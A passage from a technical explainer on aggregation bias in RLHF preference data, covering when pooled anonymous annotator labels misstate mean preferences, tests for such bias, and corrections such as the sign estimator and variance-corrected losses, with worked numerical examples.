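An episode's total rarely puts informative bounds on the value of a single turn. If each of five turns is worth between −3 and 3, a total of 4 allows any one turn to have any value in that range. If the total is 14, each turn must be worth at least 2, because the other four can contribute at most 12.

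In machine learning, the corresponding field is learning from label proportions, where researchers call each group of items a bag. Such grouped data can arise in advertising, where Apple and Google have proposed systems that protect privacy by reporting purchases only as totals.

In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data is needed to learn from totals under squared-error loss. For a given accuracy, the number of items needed grows in proportion to the bag size k, whereas earlier guarantees grew with its square or cube. Since each bag contains k items, the number of bags needed hardly depends on k, and one total is about as informative as one individual label. A larger bag's total includes noise from more labels, but two competing models' predictions of that total also tend to differ by more.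 If one model predicts more positive labels overall, that difference grows faster than the noise, so large bags are especially informative.

These results assume that the learner's bags are random samples from one population. The turns in a conversation are not random samples, because an error makes a later complaint and correction more likely. The theory therefore gives a best case for learning turn rewards from episode scores.

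### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Anonymous comparisons show a developer only the total preference for each response. Without knowing what share of the comparisons came from each group, the developer cannot estimate how often each group preferred a response by fitting a line that relates totals to group shares.

The impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies to annotators who always choose the response they value more. Suppose two annotators value response B more by 1 and a third values response A more by 1. A wins a third of the comparisons, and B's mean value is higher by 0.33. If the third annotator valued A more by 10, A would still win a third of the comparisons, but A's mean value would be higher by 2.67.

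When annotators sometimes choose the response they value less, their choices reveal a little about the strength of their preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous curve from gaps to choice probabilities, this is not enough to identify which response has the higher mean value. They take a population, multiply everyone's gaps by a large number γ, and add indifferent people until the original members make up only 1/γ of the total. The mean gaps are unchanged, but most choices are now random. If everyone has a gap of 1, A wins 73% of the time. If a tenth of people have a gap of 10 and the rest are indifferent, A wins 55% of the time, and if a hundredth have a gap of 100, it wins 50.5%. The same method works whichever response has the higher mean, so for any fixed number of comparisons, there is some population whose choices reveal almost nothing about the correct order.

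Very strong preferences are not essential to the problem. Another of their constructions has two equally large types of annotator whose choice probabilities move apart while their average stays at two thirds:

| How often each type chooses A | Reward gaps | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Pooled share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% and 66.7% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 96.7% and 36.7% | 3.37 and −0.55 | 1.41 | 3.8 | 66.7% |
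| 99.7% and 33.7% | 5.70 and −0.68 | 2.51 | 10.2 | 66.7% |

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate the variance, which rules out nearly all practical training methods. With unlimited data, that loss depends on the population only through the pooled share, which is the same for all three populations in the table.

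These results allow any mixture of people, and stronger assumptions can avoid them. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), if there are exactly two types of annotator and at least five responses, all compared with one another, the pooled shares almost always determine both types' rewards. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Five responses give ten pairwise shares for nine unknowns, which are four reward gaps for each type and the proportion of annotators in each type. Four responses give only six shares for seven unknowns. Even with five or more responses there are exceptions, as the same review cites a proof that some mixtures remain indistinguishable.

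Real annotators are unlikely to fall into exactly two types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden distribution of preferences in general, and that the developer needs rankings of three or more responses. A developer also cannot infer that people agree from the fact that a single Bradley-Terry model fits well, since the bridge distribution described earlier produces a perfect fit from people who disagree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when such a fit is possible without assuming that the model is true.

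### Four levels of information

A developer can escape these limits by recording more about who made each judgment:

| What the developer records | What unlimited data can determine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | The share who prefer each response | The mean gap, often even its sign, and the variance |
| The composition of each batch | Each group's rate, under the two conditions above | Differences within each group |
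| Linked labels, with d answers per person to the same comparison | The averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a person's chance of choosing A | Anything that depends on higher powers of p |
| Full identities, with many labels per person | Each person's gaps, and how they relate to that person's background | Whether one person's gap is comparable with another's |

Linked labels carry a code that shows which judgments came from the same person, without naming them. They make it possible to estimate the variance between people, but two answers per person may not be enough to find the sign of the mean gap. Suppose that in one population, 20% of people choose A 98% of the time and the rest choose it 38% of the time. In a second population, 20% choose A 2% of the time and the rest choose it 62% of the time. Both populations choose A half the time overall and have the same variance between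 people, but the mean gap in log-odds favours A by 0.39 in the first and B by 0.39 in the second.

| Answers per person | What the developer counts | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who chose A | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | People who chose A both times | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 3 | People who chose A all three times | 23.2% | 19.1% |

Only the third answer separates them. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show how this works in general. A person's gap is an infinite sum:

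gap = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Here pᵏ is the chance that the person chooses A k times in a row, so a developer with k answers per person can estimate its average directly. With d answers per person, the developer can estimate only the first d terms.

The terms shrink quickly enough that the number of answers per person only needs to grow with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in mean utility that the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious method is to estimate each person's gap within its allowed range and then average the estimates, but this can require a number of answers per person proportional to 1/Δ². The estimates for people with the strongest preferences can be too low but never too high, so the errors don't cancel.

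Despite the logarithm, the number of terms can still be large. In the earlier case where people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, the sum for that pair needs about 200 terms to bring the estimated difference in utility within 0.01 of the true value. Aiyer and Shao reduce the average number of answers needed per person by stopping at a random point for each person and giving extra weight to the rare long runs. In one set of simulations, this method used an average of between 1 and 2.24 answers per person.

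All of this assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two responses again may remember the earlier choice, which would make every preference look stronger than it is. Public data also contain few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao note that the Chatbot Arena dataset of January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

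Knowing each annotator's group can be enough to recover the true mean gap. Suppose one group has a gap of 4 and another a gap of −1, and the developer asks one person from each group about every pair. Both choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio is 20.1, its natural logarithm is 3, and half of that is 1.5, the true mean gap. Shirali and colleagues prove that this method works for any number of groups under the Bradley-Terry model, as long as everyone in a group has the same gap.

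Full identities also let a developer give some people's labels more weight than others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, when rewards are linear functions of fixed features, weighting labels by person can make ordinary training recover any weighted average of the population's preferences, whereas at most one set of preferences can fit anonymous labels exactly. For two people with gaps of 4 and −1, the developer would give the first person's labels 77% of the weight, which raises the pooled share to 82% and the learned gap to 1.5. However, calculating that weight requires already knowing both gaps, and the right weight changes with each pair of responses.

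## How to test for aggregation bias

Anonymous preference labels do not show how much annotators differ, so most tests for aggregation bias need extra information, such as an ID that links each person's labels or a second answer to the same question. The tests below are ordered roughly from those that use data a developer may already have to those that require collecting new data.

| Test | Data | Result that suggests a problem | Status |
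|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spread of reward gaps | Several labels per annotator, linked by a code | Clear variance between people | Published |
| 2. Transition term for each pair | The estimates from test 1 | Large terms | Term published; ranking pairs by it is a proposal |
| 3. Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons | Less explained variance in the pooled data than in its parts | Published |
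| 4. Refitting with other alternatives or groups | Three or more responses per prompt, or batch totals | Results move by more than chance | Effects published; use as a test of reward models is a proposal |
| 5. Turn ratings against conversation ratings | Both kinds of rating from the same people | The peak, end or length matters beyond the average | Method from psychology; use on chatbots is a proposal |
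| 6. Asking the same person again | A second answer after a delay | People agree with themselves much more than with each other | Retests published; the audit design is a proposal |

### The spread of reward gaps between people

Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of reward gaps from pairs of labels by the same person. Let p be an annotator's chance of choosing response A over B, and suppose each annotator judges the pair twice, independently. Two frequencies matter:

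J₁ = share who choose A both times = mean of p²

J₂ = share who choose A first and B second = mean of p(1 − p)

They add up to the mean of p, so

variance of p = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

This step is exact. To turn it into a variance of reward gaps, Shirali and colleagues treat the sigmoid as a straight line near the mean gap m. A small difference in gap then changes p by that difference times the slope, σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which gives

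variance of gaps ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)²

With gaps of 4 and −1, J₁ is 0.518 and J₂ is 0.107, so the variance of p is 0.127. The slope at the true mean gap of 1.5 is 0.149, so the formula estimates the variance of the gaps as 5.7. The true variance is 6.25.

But a developer doesn't know the mean gap, and the learned gap is a poor substitute. At the learned gap of 0.51, the slope is 0.234 and the variance estimate falls to 2.3. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by using the second-order expansion to estimate the mean gap and the variance together. This works well when disagreement is mild. For gaps of 2 and 1, it gives a mean of 1.50 and a variance of 0.25, both correct. For gaps of 4 and −1, however, the only mean gap that satisfies both equations is −2.1, which has the wrong sign. The variance of p can be calculated without a slope, so it is safer to report.

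Few datasets contain the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues therefore train a model on any two labels from one person, even for different prompts, to predict whether both choices will go a particular way. They then feed it the same pair twice to obtain J₁ and J₂. The training data may contain no such repeats, so the estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates.

If labels have no annotator code, the time people take to answer may help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as the result of evidence building up until it reaches a boundary, and estimates the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times together. In simulations and on data about choices between earlier and later rewards, the method did as well as one given the boundary in advance, while a method that used only choices had a bias that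 more data did not remove. A developer could compute the average with and without response times and treat a clear difference as a warning. When annotators judge chatbot answers, though, they spend much of the response time reading.

### Ranking pairs by the transition term

An average variance doesn't show which comparisons pooling has distorted. For that, the developer can compute the transition term for each pair. With the slope and curvature taken at the learned gap, it simplifies to

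½ × (variance of p) × (1 − 2P) / (P(1 − P))

where P is the pooled share choosing A. The pairs with the largest terms, positive or negative, go to the top of a list for inspection.

The three earlier cases show how far to trust such a list:

| Annotators' gaps | Variance of p | Estimated transition term | True Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.006 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| 4 and −1 | 0.127 | −0.068 | −0.192 |
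| 6, −1.5 and −1.5 | 0.148 | +0.027 | −0.277 |

The estimate is accurate for the first pair, but it is much too small for the second and has the wrong sign for the third. It also ranks the most distorted pair second. The term is close to zero whenever the vote is close to even, because the sigmoid has no curvature there, and a lopsided disagreement can produce an even vote.

A second list, ordered by the variance of p alone, would put these three pairs in the right order, but it would also include some pairs that pooling has not distorted. For example, if half the annotators have a gap of 4 and half have −4, the variance of p is 0.23, even though the learned gap and the mean gap are both zero. Someone still has to read the pairs near the top of both lists.

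### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a test that works on ordinary anonymous comparisons. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores in place of a single one. In the simpler version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, both of which a neural network predicts from the text. When an annotator chooses A over B, the loss is

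−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The fraction inside it is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap, so Φ gives the probability that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B. The second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the same kind of probability, with ties counting one half.

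The test statistic is the explained variance:

r² = (variance of μ over responses) / (variance of μ over responses + average of s²)

An r² of 1 would mean that the text of a response fully determines its score. Anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input lowers r². Siththaranjan and colleagues call such factors hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one of them.

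They tried it on the two halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, separately and together:

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, pooling the two sets of instructions lowered r² below its value for either set alone. The predicted ranges also seem to be wide where hidden variables matter, as they were above 0.8 in the artificial test with options numbered from 0 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also scored chatbot responses by the level that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeds, which penalises wide ranges. On the prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the categorical model scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, compared with 32.1% when they scored responses by the mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

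No single r² threshold indicates a problem. The categorical version gives an r² of 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, and the normal version gives the same value on the combined data, so r² values are comparable only within one version. Siththaranjan and colleagues knew in advance which instructions each label followed. A developer who lacks this information could split the data by a recorded attribute, such as the annotation company or the type of prompt, and check whether r² rises more than it does after random splits of the same size.

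r² can be low because annotators disagree with each other or because individual annotators are inconsistent, and the loss treats both the same way. Careless annotators would lower r² even if their tastes were identical.

The method has also done poorly at identifying individual contested pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained the normal version on every annotator's label, its AUROC was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, where guessing scores 0.5. Some of the failure may come from poor training rather than the method, because the model predicted only 53% and 57% of preferences correctly, compared with 65% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, and allows for people judging similar responses alike, raised the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582. The test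 is therefore better suited to a whole dataset than to single pairs.

### Changing the alternatives

If one Bradley-Terry model described everyone, the ranking of responses would not depend on which alternatives they competed against. To test this, a developer needs prompts with at least three responses. The developer refits the scores after giving some alternatives more weight, or after leaving out each one in turn, and counts how many pairs change order. Refitting the scores on random resamples of the original data shows how many changes to expect by chance.

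Small changes to the weights may not reveal the problem. In the earlier three-response example, where people disagree about A but agree about B and C, the pooled model wrongly ranks B first. It ranks A first only when C makes up less than about 3% of the alternatives. Leaving C out would reveal the reversal in principle, but A beats B in only 50.9% of comparisons, so a test would need about 23,000 comparisons of A with B to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead.

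A consistency check on the three shares needs far less data. Shirali and colleagues use it to prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators need not follow a Bradley-Terry model. Under a single such model,

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

In the example, the left side is 0.184 and the right side is 0.050. About 70 comparisons of each pair would give 80% power to detect the difference. Passing the check doesn't prove that people agree, since some mixed populations fit a single model exactly. A failure can have other causes, such as annotators who compare A with B on style but B with C on accuracy.

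Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. For those, the developer would need to generate a third response for a sample of prompts and collect new comparisons.

### Changing the groups

When the developer has only batch totals and uses them to estimate each group's preferences, a similar test is to merge the batches in different ways and compare the estimates. Goodman's regression assumes that members of a group behave alike wherever they are. If that holds, the estimates should differ only by chance. Geographers have long known that estimates can change when they redraw the areas behind their totals, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) describes this problem as equivalent to the ecological inference problem.

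Suppose programmers favour the shorter response 10 percentage points more often than writers do, on every kind of prompt, and everyone favours it 30 points more often on coding prompts. Four batches of equal size have these totals:

| Batch | Programmers' share | Share favouring the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first batch | 80% | 78% |
| Coding, second batch | 60% | 76% |
| Other prompts, first batch | 40% | 44% |
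| Other prompts, second batch | 20% | 42% |

Fitting a straight line to all four batches gives an estimated difference of 70 points between programmers and writers. Merging the two coding batches into one and the other two batches into another raises the estimate to 85. Merging the first coding batch with the first batch of other prompts, and the second with the second, lowers it to 10, because both merged batches then have the same mix of prompts. All three calculations use the same labels, so the different estimates show that the assumption has failed.

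The spread doesn't show which estimate is right. To choose the last one, the developer must know that prompt type matters. Estimates can agree and still be wrong if every way of merging the batches leaves the same hidden factor in place. More batches of the same kind would not show which estimate is right either. Tam Cho and Manski point out that, in election results, each new precinct adds one equation and two unknown rates. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result.

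### Turn ratings against conversation ratings

To find out whether people judge a conversation by the average of its turns, the developer asks the same people to rate both, then fits

conversation rating = a + b₁ × mean + b₂ × peak + b₃ × end + b₄ × length + error

The mean, peak and end come from the person's own turn ratings, and the peak is the rating furthest from the middle of the scale. If only the average matters, b₂, b₃ and b₄ are zero. For a user whose judgment depends half on the average and half on the last turn, b₁ and b₃ are both 0.5.

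The regression also needs the product of mean and length as a term. People who add up turns would rate a good conversation higher if it were longer and a bad one lower, and without the product these effects could cancel in b₄, the coefficient on length. A clear coefficient on the peak or the end, or no effect of length at all, counts against using return decomposition, which assumes that the rating is a plain sum over turns.

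An approximate sample size for detecting a coefficient b with 80% power is

conversations ≈ 7.85 × (variance of the error) / (b² × variance of that predictor that the others do not explain)

If the two variances are equal, detecting an extra weight of 0.2 on the last turn takes about 200 conversations. If the other predictors explain three quarters of the variation in last-turn ratings, it takes about 800 conversations. The developer should therefore choose conversations in which the peak, the end and the average differ, such as good ones that end badly.

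Generous raters give high scores to both turns and conversations, which creates a correlation unrelated to how they combine turns into an overall judgment. Including a separate constant for each rater in the regression removes it. Random error in the turn ratings instead weakens the measured relationship. If half the variance in final-turn ratings is error, the estimated weight on the final turn can be about half its true value. The weight on the average turn rating is less affected because errors partly cancel.

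The order of the questions also matters, because a conversation's ending can affect turn ratings that people give afterwards, and rating turns during the conversation may change how people think about it. To check for both effects, the developer can randomly assign people to rate turns during the conversation, afterwards or not at all, then compare the three groups' overall ratings.

### Asking the same person again

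A 60–40 vote can come from people with settled but opposite preferences, or from people who would each answer differently on another day. A second answer from the same person distinguishes them. Take two populations in which the pooled share for A is 63%:

| Annotators' gaps | Two different people agree | The same person agrees on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 53% | 79% |
| 0.51 for everyone | 53% | 53% |

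If p is again a person's chance of choosing A,

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p

so the retest also supplies the data for the variance estimator.

Preference retests for chatbots are still small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this much inconsistency. Ignoring ties, people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

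Other judgments can be steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, then repeated some questions after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Annotators gave the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and in 19 of 24 for meaning. To check attention, the researchers also included pairs of identical responses, which annotators gave the highest score in 46 of 48 judgments.

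Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect preferences. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference and that 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

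Their most striking result concerns harm labels. In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

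Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the others. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they report 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

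These numbers show that the choice of annotators matters, but the ratio is a doubtful measure of instability because it involves no repeated questions. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates five violent prompts 100 each gets a ratio of zero, while someone who carefully separates mild from severe ones gets a high ratio. This alone could make strict annotators look consistent and lenient ones look unstable. A random half of the annotators would also produce some different verdicts, so attributing the 18.6% to inconsistency requires comparing it with the change a random half produces. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

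Because people may remember their first answer when retested, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two answers and using separate sessions where possible. Reversing the order of the responses on the retest helps distinguish a stable preference from a habit of choosing the left-hand response. A perfectly consistent annotator may still interpret the question differently from everyone else, for example by reading "helpful" as "informative" when others read it as "supportive". Only interviews or more specific questions would reveal this difference.

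### A small audit

An audit can estimate lasting disagreement with four judgments per pair. Two randomly chosen annotators each judge the pair, with no option for a tie, and judge it again a week later with the responses in reverse order. Each pair then gets a score:

- 1 if both people repeat their own answer and they disagree with each other
- −½ if both people contradict themselves
- 0 in every other case

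The score is self-agreement minus agreement between people, so its average over many pairs estimates twice the variance of p. If everyone has the same reward gap for a pair, the expected score is zero no matter how inconsistent their answers are.

The number of pairs for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

pairs ≈ (1.96 s₀ + 0.84 s₁)² / d²

Here d is the expected score, and s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the score if people do not differ and if they do, respectively. For gaps of 1 and −1, d is 0.107, s₀ is 0.433 and s₁ is 0.460.

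| Annotators' gaps on a typical pair | Expected score | Pairs | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 0.254 | 22 | 88 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.107 | 134 | 536 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.030 | about 1,650 | about 6,600 |

A reasonable audit would use 300 pairs and 60 annotators, with each annotator judging ten pairs twice. That makes 1,200 judgments, or $600 at the $0.50 per judgment that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their cost examples. An audit of this size would detect a typical disagreement of about 0.8 in either direction. Ghafouri and colleagues advise 15 to 20 repeats per person for rating individual annotators, but an audit of the average gains more from extra people than from extra repeats. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, which is not quite true because each person judges several, so the developer should resample whole annotators when estimating the margin of error.

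The pairs should be a random sample taken before any filtering for agreement, since filtering removes the disagreement the audit is meant to measure. Even then, an average near zero could hide a few pairs that badly divide raters if most pairs are uncontroversial.

Two people per pair are too few to rank individual pairs. To rank them, the developer could choose 20 important pairs, such as refusals or political questions, and have 50 people judge each one twice. In the case with gaps of 4 and −1, this would estimate the variance of p, 0.127, with a standard error of about 0.03. This second stage requires 2,000 judgments. If the reward model is also trained on whole conversations, a third stage could collect ratings of each turn and of the conversation overall for at least 200 conversations.

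## How to correct for aggregation bias

Corrections for aggregation bias differ mainly in how much the developer must know about who gave each label. If the developer has only anonymous comparisons, the correction must rely on an assumption about how people disagree. The developer can replace parts of that assumption with data by collecting extra labels, tracking which labels came from the same person, or recording which groups people belong to.

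### Anonymous comparisons and symmetric disagreement

The easiest correction changes only the loss. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes fitting the scores that mispredict the fewest choices, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. If disagreement is symmetric around the mean, most choices in every pair favour the response with the higher mean reward, so with enough data these scores rank every pair correctly.

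The sign estimator corrects the ranking in the earlier three-response example, where people disagree only about A and ordinary training wrongly ranks B first. A wins a majority against each of B and C, so the estimator ranks A first, matching the mean rewards.

In general, the method recovers only the order of the responses. If rewards are linear functions of fixed features, it also recovers the gaps between their rewards up to a common factor, which the developer can account for when setting the weight on reward in reinforcement learning. The method's error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

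Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without forcing their disagreements to be symmetric. The learned reward did not match the population's true preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard training.

The sign estimator fails when disagreement is lopsided. With gaps (A minus B) of 6, −1.5 and −1.5, the mean favours A but most choices favour B, so the estimator picks B, as standard training does.

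A developer with several annotators per pair can get a similar result by training on majority labels. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. When disagreement is symmetric and panels are large, this ranking matches the ranking by mean reward, but the learned gaps between responses are still exaggerated.

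### Two quality labels per response

The anchor method of Fang and colleagues also works with anonymous annotators. Comparisons alone cannot determine how widely opinions vary, so the method adds two coarse labels for each response, such as "acceptable" and "good". Each label records how the response compares with a fixed threshold.

Suppose opinions of a response follow a normal distribution, and shares q₁ and q₂ of people place it above the two thresholds. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points below which a standard normal distribution has those shares. Then

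standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + standard deviation × z₁

In the earlier example, the thresholds are 2 and 4 and the shares are 84% and 50%, so z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0. These values give the standard deviation of 2 and the mean of 4.

During training, the developer adds the loss on the comparisons to the loss on the quality labels. Fang and colleagues kept most of the gain in RewardBench accuracy with only half the quality labels. When they used the model to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a penalty for a wide spread improved the choice. On a separate benchmark of human preferences, however, two of the three versions trained on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

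Fang and colleagues made the quality labels by using two cutoffs to sort another AI model's scores into three levels. These labels don't depend on whether people agree about a response, so the learned spread may not match human disagreement. To correct a population average, the developer should ask a random sample of that population whether responses are acceptable. The people sampled would also need to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

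The formula also depends on opinions being normally distributed. If opinion splits into two camps, the same half of people may call a response both acceptable and good. Both z values are then 0, and the formula divides by zero.

### Linked labels and the variance-corrected loss

If a code links each person's labels, the developer can estimate the variance of their reward gaps, V, and build it into the loss. Shirali and colleagues replace the usual probability σ(g), where g is the model's gap between A and B, with

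P(A preferred to B) = σ(g) + (α/2) σ″(g) V

The model then no longer has to shrink g to account for disagreement. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and the second-order expansion gives α = 1. The formula can produce a negative probability, so Shirali and colleagues replace very small values with a fixed minimum before taking the logarithm.

They tested the loss in an artificial world with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Three equal-sized groups preferred responses 10 steps before the prompt's position, at that position and 10 steps after it. The mean reward was highest near the two outer positions, but ordinary direct preference optimization favoured the middle. With an α of 1, the corrected policy favoured the outer positions, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best policy. Their experiments with language models used a different correction, so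 this one has not yet been tested on real text.

When people disagree strongly, knowing the exact variance is not enough, because the right correction also depends on how the gaps are distributed across people. The table shows two corrections applied to the earlier cases, using the true variance in each. One multiplies the learned gap by √(1 + πV/8), which is right for normally distributed gaps. The other solves the second-order formula above for g, with α set to 1.

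| Annotators' gaps | Variance | True mean gap | Learned gap, uncorrected | Normal formula | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 4 and −1 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| 6, −1.5 and −1.5 | 12.5 | 1 | −0.18 | −0.45 | −2.48, 0.09 or 2.21 |

Both corrections work when disagreement is mild. For gaps of 4 and −1, one corrects too little and the other too much. In the last case, the normal formula strengthens the reversed preference, and the second-order formula has three solutions.

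More than one gap can give the same corrected probability, because that probability does not always rise with the gap. Near a gap of zero, its slope is the sigmoid's slope multiplied by 1 − αV/4. With an α of 1, the slope there turns negative once the variance V exceeds 4, so a training step meant to raise the probability of A lowers A's score. A sensible precaution is to cap V below 4/α and use one of the methods below for pairs that exceed the cap.

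### One label from every group

As the earlier example with two groups showed, unanimous choices reveal the mean gap when one person from each group judges every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group with a gap of g_i chooses A with odds of exp(g_i), and the odds of n groups multiply:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n) = exp(n × mean gap)

Shirali and colleagues therefore discard all other pairs and train on the unanimous labels with the loss

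loss = −log σ(n × gap between the chosen and rejected responses)

The factor n is essential. Without it, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn the sum of the gaps.

With gaps of 6, −1.5 and −1.5, this method recovers the true mean of 1, whereas pooling reverses the preference. But all three groups agree on only 3.5% of such pairs, and the method discards the rest. They all choose B on only about one pair in 600. Agreement quickly becomes rarer as the number of groups grows. Ten groups that are all indifferent between two responses agree on one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains a policy directly from comparisons and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement.

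The researchers tested the method on text by relabelling Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on one random group's label per pair agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained by direct preference optimization, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers kept drawing new simulated labels for each pair until the groups agreed. The experiment therefore supports the loss function but doesn't measure the effect of its main drawback, which is having to discard pairs on which the groups disagree.

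Filtering ordinary data for agreement does not have the same effect. Suppose two annotators drawn at random from a large population judge each pair. The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are the square of the pooled odds, so the loss above returns the uncorrected pooled gap. With gaps of 4 and −1, the pooled gap is 0.51.

### A small identified sample

Asking every group about every pair is expensive, and many developers already have a large set of anonymous comparisons. Researchers in ecological inference often add a small sample of individual records to their group totals. The following proposal applies that idea to reward data.

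Suppose 10,000 anonymous comparisons pose the same kind of choice, such as blunt against gentle feedback, and come equally from two groups. Group 1 has a gap of 4 and group 2 a gap of −1, though the developer doesn't know this. The anonymous labels give the pooled share precisely. By the accounting identity,

group 2's rate = 2 × pooled share − group 1's rate

so the developer needs new labels from only one group. The choice of group matters a great deal. These are the approximate standard errors of the estimated mean gap when the developer buys 400 labels with known group membership:

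| How the developer uses the 400 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 from each group, without the anonymous data | 0.28 |
| All from group 1, with the anonymous data | 0.17 |
| All from group 2, with the anonymous data | 0.63 |

Group 1 chooses A 98% of the time. The sigmoid is nearly flat at that rate, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the reward gap. The developer should therefore measure group 1's rate directly and calculate the other group's less extreme rate by subtraction. With the anonymous data, 400 labels from group 1 give the same precision as about 1,030 labels split equally between the groups without it. A pilot of perhaps 50 labels per group would show which group has the more extreme preferences.

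The design depends on knowing what share of the anonymous labels each group supplied. If group 1 had supplied 55% of them instead of 50%, the estimated mean gap would be 1.67 instead of 1.5, an error as large as the standard error. The people in the small sample must also behave like the members of their group who supplied the anonymous labels.

### Individual models with shrinkage

With several ratings from each person, the developer can correct for how individuals use the scale. The PEBS method of Raj works in three steps:

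1. Train one reward model on everybody's judgments.
2. For each annotator, fit a straight line from the model's scores to that person's ratings.
3. Pull each person's slope and offset towards the population average, more so when the person's data are few.

The third step is shrinkage. For the slope,

final slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = variance of slopes between people / (that variance + sampling variance of this person's slope)

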